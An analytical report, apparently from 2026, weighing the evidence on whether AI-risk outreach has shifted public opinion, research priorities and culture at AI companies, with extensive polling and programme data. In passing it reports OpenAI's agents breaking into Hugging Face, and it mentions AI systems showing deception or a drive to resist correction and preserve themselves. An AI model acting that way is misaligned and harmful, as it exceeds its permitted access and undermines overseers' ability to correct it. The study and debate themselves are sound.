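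Events can quickly make an issue more important to the public. In January 2026, before the conflict with Iran, 43% of Americans were very concerned about petrol and energy prices. By July 60% were, and by October 74%. No advertising campaign can match that 31-point rise. In June, The Argument, a political magazine, discussed what might do the same for AI. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, one of the speakers, worried that it would take a crisis. A colleague drew a comparison with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened.

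The Hugging Face incident cost most Americans nothing, whereas a war that raises petrol prices affects nearly every household each week. 80,000 Hours expects further AI incidents to make people suddenly worry more about AI and consider it more important. It may be right, but Quinnipiac's main figure barely changed after the Hugging Face incident, the only clear test so far.

Decades of campaigning on climate change suggest that outreach alone may not make an issue a priority. In October, Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters how important 11 topics were to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the war in Iran as the leading topics. Climate change came last, with 29% calling it extremely important, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*.

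### Had outreach prepared the ground?

The best argument for outreach is that it helps people understand events when they happen. On this view, years of books, videos and briefings gave journalists and politicians a ready explanation when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and gave the public some reason to take Coxon seriously. 80,000 Hours describes a "huge cascading shift" in attitudes as more people have spoken up.

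There is some support for the idea that people respond more strongly to an AI incident if they already know the argument for AI risk. The Hugging Face incident alone had done little to alarm most of Engagious's participants, who first heard of it from the firm's script. They did respond to an explanation, but it came after the event, and nobody had tested whether people who already knew the argument responded more strongly.

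The timing also offers a weak case for outreach. Politicians reacted to Coxon within days, which would be surprising if they had never heard of AI existential risk. But by September they might have heard of it through outreach, the July incident or the chief executives who had been estimating the odds of disaster for years. Musk had said the chance of AI destroying humanity could be as high as 20%. Coxon's resignation is also hard to classify, because it was both a news event and an attempt to warn the public. It cost almost nothing compared with a sponsored video.

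An outreach group could have used its own advertising to test whether outreach makes people respond more strongly to a later incident. Suppose the Future of Life Institute had randomly chosen half of America's television markets in February and shown its advertisements only there. Later events would have reached both halves alike. If the share of people ranking AI among their top three issues had then risen by 10 points where the advertisements ran and by 6 points elsewhere, the advertisements would account for the extra 4 points. A poll in June would show how much of that gap existed before the incident, and the rest would be due to the advertisements making people more responsive to it.

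This test would need a fairly large poll. If about 20% of people rank AI that high, detecting a gap of 4 percentage points on a single date would take about 1,570 people in each half (2 × 0.16 × 7.84 / 0.04², the sample-size formula for trials). It would take more people to compare the gap in June with the gap in September, and still more because people in one market share local news. Such polls would still cost little beside an $8 million campaign. Nobody seems to have published a test like this.

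Cheaper studies would also help. Pollsters could ask the same people about AI every few months and record which videos or articles they remembered, though people who watch such videos differ from those who don't. Groups that brief lawmakers could check whether those they had briefed spoke up sooner after Coxon's posts than similar lawmakers they hadn't yet briefed. They could also compare what lawmakers said with the arguments in the briefings, since a politician who explains why an AI system might resist correction probably learned it from someone.

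Outreach in English has concentrated on America and Britain, where people are gloomy about AI, but this doesn't show that outreach caused the gloom. In Ipsos's 2026 survey, 85% of respondents in China saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 38% in the United States. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled.

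The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that talk of extinction explains the difference. AI researchers educated in Asia rated the risk of extinction higher than those educated in North America or Europe, yet much of the Asian public is optimistic. The column argues that people's views depend partly on whether AI replaces expertise they have or provides expertise they lack. Differences by income also fit the economic explanation better. In a 2025 poll, 60% of Americans with household incomes above $200,000 thought AI would bring more benefit than harm to their day-to-day lives. Among those with incomes below $50,000, only 26% thought so. If books and talks about extinction had caused the pessimism, one might expect it to be greatest among the well-off, who probably encounter more of them.

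### Partisan division

Outreach could also do harm even when it draws attention. If one political party adopts AI risk as its cause, the other may reject it, which would make it harder to pass laws that need votes from both.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives feared AI would end humanity, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. The gap opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives' views barely changed. The same panel answered in both years, so any bias in how YouGov recruits people matters less for this comparison than it would for a single figure.

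General concern about AI has also become more common among Democrats than Republicans. In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The parties were level by June 2025, and by June 2026 the share was 56% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans. In September the AP-NORC poll found a 22-point gap between the parties on whether AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

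Outreach may have had little to do with this split. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, and that Democrats have since lost almost all their favorable opinion of them. Since 2024, a Republican administration has taken office and made AI a national project. President Trump has dismissed calls for more regulation because he wants to stay ahead of China, and people often adopt their party leader's view of an unfamiliar subject. Outreach groups also worked hard to avoid a split. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined the same forum on AI in Washington on 15 September.

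The political division over AI is a matter of degree. In Politico's poll, 17% of voters on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and 44% of those on the right wanted a pause. Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to want the government to keep AI under human control. Clearer Thinking's survey found no statistically significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI, and all the characteristics it measured together explained only 8% of the differences between people.

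These are good reasons not to call AI risk a partisan issue yet, but the trend matters more than the present level. Concern among conservatives hasn't fallen, so the warnings probably haven't put them off. But the warnings don't seem to have persuaded them either, while liberals' views changed a great deal over the same three years. Campaigners could widen the gap if they raise the national average mainly by persuading more liberals. Reporting results separately for each party would show them whether this is happening.

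### Distraction from present harms

Critics who work on discrimination, surveillance or workers' rights often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this argument carefully in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group. They accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but they object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future people, because no present harm could ever outweigh the result.

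Critics think the subject suits AI companies, which can fund safety research and look responsible without losing money now. As evidence of influence, they cite a fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, that placed a technology policy fellow in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later helped lead the Senate's work on AI.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the charge that talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's other harms. National polls from 2026 also suggest that people can become more worried about extinction without worrying less about other harms. About two-thirds of Democrats told the Associated Press in September that they were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, even though liberals had also become much more worried about extinction. In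 March, 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, about twice as many as worried about the end of the human race.

Lawmakers and funders have limited time and money, and no experiment on the public can show how lawmakers and funders use them. The Heinrich example shows that one group gained access, but not that the Senate neglected another matter as a result. A better test would be to count the hearings, bills and grants that dealt with present harms before and after the 2023 extinction statement, preferably in comparison with a country where the statement got less attention. Some subjects could well have lost attention even if others gained it, since there may be only one hearing on AI in a busy month.

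The claim that extinction talk costs companies nothing has become harder to defend. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns and postponed its plan to sell shares to the public, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). These decisions must have cost the company money, but it is unclear whether outreach influenced them.

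### Violence

After the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, critics of the movement said its warnings encourage violence. The argument has some merit, because someone who believes that a few named people are about to kill everyone may come to see an attack on them as self-defence. A message that reaches tens of millions will also reach some people who are unstable or looking for a cause, however carefully it is worded. Anger, which predicted action in Social Change Lab's experiment, is useful to a campaign that wants signatures, but it is also the emotion most likely to lead to violence.

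The case is weak evidence. The suspect's reported posts suggest that he had met the argument, but they can't show that it made him violent. One attack is also too few for a comparison with other movements, some of which have had violent members for reasons that had little to do with their message.

Campaigners oppose violence on practical as well as moral grounds. They argue that an attack on one executive wouldn't stop his company, let alone its competitors, and would make governments less willing to listen to anyone who shared the attacker's fears. Transformer's argument about the harm of silence applies here too, because people who hear about AI risk only from angry strangers online never hear anyone explain why violence would fail. If the risk is real, a proven link between outreach and violence would be a reason to warn people differently, but would hardly justify hiding the danger from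 everyone else.

How campaigners warn people may matter a good deal. 80,000 Hours wrote its December appeal for people who feel powerless, and suggested things they could do that week, such as visiting a representative or talking to friends. Frightened people are probably more dangerous when they are given nothing to do, though no study of AI outreach has tested that. Campaigners can at least reject violence plainly whenever they describe the danger, and direct people's anger at decisions and laws instead of at someone's home.

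## Effects on research priorities

Outreach could change what researchers study without measurably changing public opinion, because very few people work on making advanced AI safe. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents. A campaign that brought in 100 more full-time researchers would enlarge the field by about 9%, though a national survey would not detect the change. It could attract newcomers or persuade existing AI researchers to change subject. Both happen, but it is hard to know how many of these people would have entered the field anyway.

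### Courses and fellowships

A common route into the field starts when someone hears the argument from a friend, a book or a video. They then take a short course, win a place on a research fellowship and look for a job. A few of the people Abramovitch questioned said Rob Miles's videos had started them on this route. Most of the evidence comes from courses and fellowships because they keep better records than video makers do.

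BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) criticises BlueDot for not defining an impactful role, describing its method or saying how many graduates the percentage covers. Longterm Wiki gives a higher figure for BlueDot's 2022 students, with 37% working full-time on AI safety. The two figures may measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that the course has got worse.

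MATS, a fellowship that pairs about 120 people at a time with about 100 mentors, publishes more than most fellowships. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% of the fellows who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Those fellows were presumably among the keenest, so the figure for all fellows may be lower.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, published in 2024, reports a survey of MATS alumni, 46% of whom replied. In it, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, 10% thought the fellowship had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% thought it had done so by one to six months. MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and that their views on what caused their success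 are subjective.

Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says it would not exist without the MATS fellowship. Jesse Hoogland, a founder of the research group Timaeus, says its line of research would probably have started anyway, but more than a year later. Ryan Kidd of MATS thinks this kind of speed-up is the main effect to look for, since the fellowship mostly aims to get talented people into the field faster. If Kidd is right, counting how many alumni have jobs misses much of the benefit.

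### Who would have come anyway

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes of this kind. Donors have spent at least $70 million on such programmes, but none of the 17 had published a comparison between its graduates and similar people who didn't take part. Two had published the response rates of the surveys behind their claims. Only AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

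The missing comparison matters because courses attract people who are already interested. In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that such motivated people are the most likely to have found another way into the field, so the results MATS attributes to its teaching may come from its skill at choosing people.

A graduate's new job adds to the field only if the graduate wouldn't have found such a job anyway and the employer wouldn't have hired somebody equally good. Suppose 60 of a programme's 100 graduates work in AI safety 18 months later, but so do 40 of 100 similar people whom it narrowly rejected. The programme then accounts for 20 of the 60 jobs. If employers would otherwise have filled half of those 20 with equally good candidates, the programme has added 10 people to the field, a sixth of the 60 it could report.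 None of the 17 programmes had published anything on what employers would have done. 80,000 Hours came closest, reporting 15 cases in which it had found a candidate whom the employer wasn't otherwise considering.

The same researcher may appear in the results of a video channel, a course and a fellowship. Each may have been necessary for her to enter the field, but a funder who adds up their totals will count her three times.

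Thomas-Walters proposes a test that needs no new surveys. Nearly all of these programmes score their applicants and reject most of them, and people just above the cutoff are probably much like people just below it. If far more of those just above it end up in AI safety, the programme probably made the difference. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. Researchers can look up online where most people work and what they have published. But telling a success rate of 60% from one of 40% takes at least 94 people on each side of the cutoff (2 × 0.24 × 7.84 / 0.2²). Few programmes have that many applicants near the cutoff, so they would have to pool their data.

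Some organisers doubt that this would measure what they care about. One who worked with ML4Good, which runs training camps, said that its camps exist mainly for the best three participants out of 15, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A test at the cutoff would not measure the effect on those three. Thomas-Walters answers that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Organisers may not be very good at spotting them either. When a senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, the two who had since done best had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

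Kidd also objects that AI is advancing so quickly that every cohort counts, and that mentors who volunteer their time want the best fellows. This is a fair argument against choosing fellows by lottery, as one commenter had suggested, but not against examining past applicants, which doesn't slow anyone down. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment and promising to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

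The field may now have plenty of beginners. Weronika Żurek, whose review Thomas-Walters cites, expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from research programmes in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese found in the whole field a year earlier. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and people who can judge grants. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* quotes a similar comment, which adds that most fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies. On this view, a video that sends another thousand students to apply mostly adds to the competition for places, while one that reaches a hospital administrator or a professor could help much more.

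Critics also worry that some recruits will end up making AI more powerful. In the MATS survey, only 1.4% said they were working on AI capabilities, though people who had left for such jobs may have been less willing to reply. The problem is smaller than it sounds because more people work on capabilities than on safety. If 1,000 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, a programme that sends 500 people to each enlarges the first group by 50% and the second by 5%. But the two kinds of work are hard to separate. Researchers still disagree, for example, about whether training chatbots on human ratings has made AI safer or mainly made it more useful.

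### Persuading people who already do AI research

Working AI researchers don't need years of training, and some could become the mentors the field lacks. *Reshaping the AI Industry*, an essay on LessWrong, starts from a rough estimate that one hour of research goes to safety for every 49 that go to other AI work. If so, AI researchers could double the effort on safety by giving it another 2% of their time. The essay argues that this shift is hard to bring about because new information mostly changes the minds of people who know little about a subject, while specialists respond better to a new way of looking at what they already know.

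It isn't obvious which group AI researchers belong to. In Field's survey, 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, but only 21% knew instrumental convergence that well, and only 8% knew coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Two-thirds of respondents were academics and about 9% were safety researchers, most of whom had been through the fellowship that paid for the survey.

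Respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can switch off and thought catastrophic risks were overstated, while others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Those familiar with AI safety ideas were more likely to hold the second view. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

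Safety researchers probably explain part of this gap, because they know the terms and hardly any of them think the off switch is enough. They may have made up as much as two-fifths of the people who knew about scalable oversight. If so, and if none of them trusted the off switch, about 25% of the others who knew the term trusted it. That is still below 41%, but the remaining gap that teaching might explain is smaller.

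Field also tested teaching directly. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading a short passage. Field drew the statements from Vael Gates's 2022 interviews, using an AI model to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts and rewording the nine most common. Chance decided which of four passages each person read:

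- an account of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"
- a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, as a baseline that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction

Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing. This fits Gates's earlier finding that machine learning researchers prefer material by their colleagues. Some readers objected to their passage's style of argument, and one complained that the passage extrapolated "naively from a graph". Concern about AI risk rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages hardly differed in their effects.

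Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews and may be defensive about them. That may be true, but the trial was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage. Given how much their answers varied, a trial of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about one point on the five-point scale, or 0.6 points if it adjusts well for earlier answers. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved the public by less than 0.3 points. To detect an effect of 0.28 points, Field would have needed at least 100 people per passage, which would mean emailing more than 4,000 researchers at a 10% response rate.

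Larger surveys show that many AI researchers already want more work on safety. AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016, when 352 replied (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). In the 2023 round, 2,778 people took part (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*), and about 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, according to DailyAI. In the latest round, from December 2024, 72% supported more or much more safety research, according to Portfolio.

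So support barely moved between 2023 and 2024, although the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster doubled from 5% to 10%. As with the Harvard audience, the mean is a better guide, and it rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. All of these answers predate the mass campaigns of 2025 and 2026, so they can't reflect those campaigns' effects.

People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such surveys. Paul Christiano discussed how much this could matter in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), supposing that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply. If the same were true of people who want more safety research, the 72% would fall to about 46% of everyone invited, which is still a great many researchers. In a group of 100, 46 supporters replying at three times the rate of the other 54 would send in 72% of the replies.

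It is less clear what AI researchers mean by safety. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would help spread false information, but only 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. A third wanted AI to develop faster. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, behind misuse, misinformation and jobs. Like the public, many AI researchers therefore accept that the risk is real, but few put it first.

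Researchers at the leading companies rarely appear in these surveys because they publish less, and they may hold different views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company staff that it would lead to explosive growth. Company staff may have come to expect such growth through their own work, or the companies may attract people who already expected it. In either case, outreach would have played little part.

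### Counting research years

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) offers a way to measure changes in what researchers do, using a unit called the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by an average research scientist at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with specially designed inputs).

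For each participant in a programme, the model adds up the years of a 60-year career, weighting each year:

QARYs = role × ability × sum over the career of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

The benefit of the programme is the total with it minus the total without it. The Center estimates this in stages. One of its examples is its Trojan Detection Challenge, a $65,000 contest at a leading conference. Teams competed to find trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model.

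| Stage | What the Center assumes | QARYs |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 200 people each shift 1% of a 60-year career to adversarial robustness | 120 |
| Role | A professor counts as 10 scientists, an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one | 45 |
| Relevance | Work on trojans is worth 10 times as much as work on adversarial robustness | 360 |
| Time | Productivity varies, some people leave AI, and each year's delay makes research 20% less valuable | 26 |

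The relevance stage replaces the simple 1% shift with a more detailed guess. The Center assumes that the scientists, professors and PhD students already spent half their time on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and half on subjects with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. The contest then moves 2% of their research to trojans, which raises the average to 5.15 (0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10). The Center assumes that engineers, who made up a large share of the entrants, don't change their work after the contest.

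The final stage cuts the total so sharply because a year of research done ten years from now counts for only about a tenth as much as one done today (0.8¹⁰). The Center discounts later research because it thinks people who enter a young subject early help to shape it. Others think the most useful safety research will have to wait for more advanced AI, which would justify a much smaller discount. A high discount also favours persuading working researchers over teaching students, who may not do their best work for years.

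Dividing 26 QARYs by the cost gives about 390 per million dollars, allowing for rounding. The Center's social event at the same conference cost $5,200 and scored 29,000 per million, mainly because it cost little per person and attracted many professors. But the Center counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The model's estimate for the event is 150 QARYs, and it's hard to believe that it did more for safety than two of the contests combined.

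The Center describes most of its model's assumptions as first guesses made after "a short moment of thought", and says that plausible views about which research is relevant could change the results more than a thousandfold. It was also judging its own programmes, which it rated as better value than paying a scientist directly. The model is more useful as a list of things to find out than as an estimate. The most important is how much the programmes change participants' research, which the Center suggests measuring by comparing participants' publications before and after a programme with those of similar researchers who didn't attend.

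### Why the field has grown

In 2022 McAleese estimated that 300 people worked on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as policy. By September 2025 the figures were 600 and 500. These are probably too low, since a commenter pointed out that dozens of organisations were missing. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, 80,000 Hours estimates several thousand, including people at universities and the leading companies.

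Safety research remains a small part of AI research. AI Impacts found 19,874 email addresses for people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. McAleese's 600 technical safety researchers equal about 3% of that number, though many of them, and many other AI researchers, publish elsewhere. The LessWrong essay's ratio of 1 to 49 is 2%. Both figures are too rough to show whether the share has risen. AI research as a whole has also grown quickly, so the share could have stayed the same while the safety field doubled.

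The field's growth could be due to funding rather than outreach. Longterm Wiki puts charitable funding for AI safety at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. Fellowships were turning away most of their applicants, so the number of paid places probably limited growth more than a lack of interest did, at least among beginners. Outreach may still have helped to raise the money, because some donors presumably first came across the argument about AI risk in books and essays.

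Better AI systems also fit the timing. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out and the year by which researchers gave this a 50% chance moved from 2059 to 2047, the largest shift in the series. ChatGPT also gave safety researchers something to study, whereas earlier researchers had mostly had to reason about systems that didn't exist. By 2023, the Center for AI Safety could argue that language models already showed forms of deception.

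Companies also had commercial reasons to hire alignment researchers. A chatbot that ignores its users' intentions is a bad product, so a company would pay for some alignment research even if nobody had warned it about extinction. This commercial motive is a better explanation for research on getting current systems to follow instructions than for research on systems that might resist correction.

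Governments probably account for much of the growth in non-technical work, which rose fivefold while technical research doubled. Kidd expects the strongest researchers to prefer certain employers, now including Britain's AI Security Institute, to a fellowship. Governments also help decide what the field studies. Their representatives worked with AI developers and dozens of academics to draw up *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which builds on the International AI Safety Report.

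Outreach could have contributed to all of these except the improvement in AI itself, but that outreach was mostly the older kind, aimed at donors, officials and researchers. McAleese's count ended just as campaigns were turning to the general public. BlueDot could test whether videos bring people into research by checking whether applications to its courses rose after 80,000 Hours' AI 2027 video reached millions of people, and whether the extra applicants were still in the field a year later.

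## Effects on the culture of AI companies

The people who build the most advanced AI know the argument for AI existential risk better than almost any other audience, and many of them accept it but keep building. This is the hardest case for supporters of outreach to explain, because they usually assume that people who take the danger seriously will act more carefully. Some critics also say the warnings are partly responsible for the companies' existence.

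### Did the warnings start a race?

A 2017 blog post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, links OpenAI's founding to warnings about AI risk. According to the post, DeepMind, a London company, was the clear leader in advanced AI before OpenAI existed. Elon Musk was worried by the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but he thought a colony on Mars might offer a refuge. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, replied that AI would follow people there. Musk decided he had to act, and he and Sam Altman founded OpenAI, a billion-dollar nonprofit that would work on safer AI.

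The post argues that this made things worse. A company with a comfortable lead can stop to check its work. Once it has a close rival, it may skip safety steps for fear that the rival will get there first, which gives the rival a reason to hurry too. OpenAI also planned to publish its research, which would help others catch up, and it took money and attention that might have gone to safety research. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant ever to OpenAI to get a board seat for its director, Holden Karnofsky, and the grant was bigger than the foundation's recent grants to four AI safety groups combined.

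The blogger thought it more likely that neither company's research led towards superintelligence, in which case OpenAI was mainly a distraction. That reassurance no longer holds, because AI has begun to help build its own successors across the industry, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Anthropic's founders also worried about AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls asking himself whether to work in the field. He concluded that a company could reduce the risk for everyone by building AI carefully and showing its rivals that this was possible, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

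The usual reply to this charge is that others would have built powerful AI anyway. DeepMind was trying before OpenAI existed. Amodei says he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up medical research. Meta, whose leaders didn't sign the extinction statement in 2023, also builds advanced models. These examples make it very likely that somebody would have built powerful AI without the warnings, but the charge would still hold if the warnings brought the date forward.

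Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent them on alignment. But he also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. If the warnings only shortened that early period, they may have done little harm. But the race continued after models became worth studying, so it is probably shortening the useful years as well.

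Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Google's budgets and internal plans would show whether it sped up in response to OpenAI's main releases or had already planned to. OpenAI's first researchers and donors could say what they would have done instead. It would also help to know how far the best company founded without any fear of AI lagged behind the leaders each year. A gap of three months would suggest that the worried founders did little to speed up AI development, although a follower that learns from the leaders' published work will look closer than it would have been alone. For now, the record supports a modest version of the charge, that fear of AI helped persuade a wealthy donor to fund a competitor to DeepMind.

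### Why frightened people keep building

Jacob Coxon resigned after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In posts that TheWrap (2026) quotes, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first.

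Warnings about AI risk can fail to make a company stop if its staff believe a rival would be more dangerous. Suppose the staff of one company think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if they build superintelligence first and a 15% chance if a rival does. They carry on because they think stopping would add 5 points to the risk. The rival's staff believe the same about themselves and carry on too. The two companies rush to beat each other, which raises the risk to 20% whoever wins. Now suppose an outreach campaign convinces both that the danger is twice as great as they thought. Their estimates become 20% and 30%, so they think stopping would add 10 points, and each has a stronger reason to stay in the race.

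So more fear won't necessarily slow such companies. To slow down, they would need either an agreement to do so together or a reason to doubt that they are more careful than their competitors. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that AI developers continue both because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible companies.

### From private talk to public statements

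In 2017 AI existential risk was a marginal topic even among people who built AI. One commenter on the post about OpenAI had worked at a machine learning startup and remembered lunchtime debates in which people expected superintelligence to matter eventually but couldn't see how their own models would lead to it. Another knew someone at a leading research group who worried more about being murdered by people who feared superintelligence than about superintelligence itself. An anonymous programmer reported losing interest in the argument because of death threats, though another commenter doubted the story and asked for names. Good conversations about the risk spread slowly, and Vael Gates's interviews with researchers didn't come until 2022.

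If Coxon is right, such talk was widespread at the leading companies by 2026. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrases for the press but express fear in private. After he posted, someone at Anthropic wrote in an internal chat that "Jacob took the group chat public", and a colleague replied that this was a good thing, according to a New York Times report summarised by Business Today (2026).

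Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He thought the risk from present models was low. Marks wrote that concern generally increases with seniority and that many staff "desperately want to slow down".

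Both men lead safety teams, so they are among the people at Anthropic most likely to worry, and Marks was giving an impression. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% that machine learning researchers gave in 2022 when AI Impacts asked about losing control of advanced AI, so a figure like his does not set company staff apart. It was new, however, for senior people still working at a leading company to voice such worries under their own names.

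Coxon's contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic is also a rough test of whether understanding the stakes makes a company cautious. If it does, Anthropic should behave much better, but he concluded that neither was acting responsibly. He is one person, though one of the few who have worked at both.

### Hiring and leverage

Amodei thinks concern about AI risk changes companies' conduct partly through hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says that rivals then almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates will name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, and so mislead its rivals. He also objects that Anthropic is drawing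 others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. In addition, a worried researcher who picks Anthropic isn't at OpenAI to raise objections there, which may partly explain the difference that Coxon saw.

Staff can also act together, as employees of AI companies did on 28 July 2026 when they published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), it had 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies. By September it had more than 1,300. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was a request to prepare for a slowdown,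 not to begin one.

The signatories addressed Washington, not their employers, so they probably risked little by signing. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives, including Amodei, also signed. The number of signatories would also be more informative if we knew how many of their colleagues had read the statement and decided not to sign.

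The statement may still have been useful, because staff at each company could see what their competitors' staff thought. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had used the same approach earlier in the year in a letter about military AI, which TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes. They argued that the government was exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this worked only while nobody knew where the others stood. Similarly, people who have signed a statement with a thousand others find it harder to believe that nobody else will act responsibly.

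A resignation is a far greater sacrifice, which makes it a better sign of what someone believes. Jon Benton left Anthropic shortly before Coxon and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", according to Sharma (2026) in *From AI race to AI brakes*. Ghaffary reports that several other safety staff left major companies in the same months. But each departure leaves one fewer person at these companies who is worried about the risk. Paul Christiano instead joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that September, while saying that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

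### The pause that Anthropic dropped

A company's commitments are easier to check than its employees' feelings. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which made if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, the company would need stricter safeguards before going further, and would pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies later adopted similar policies.

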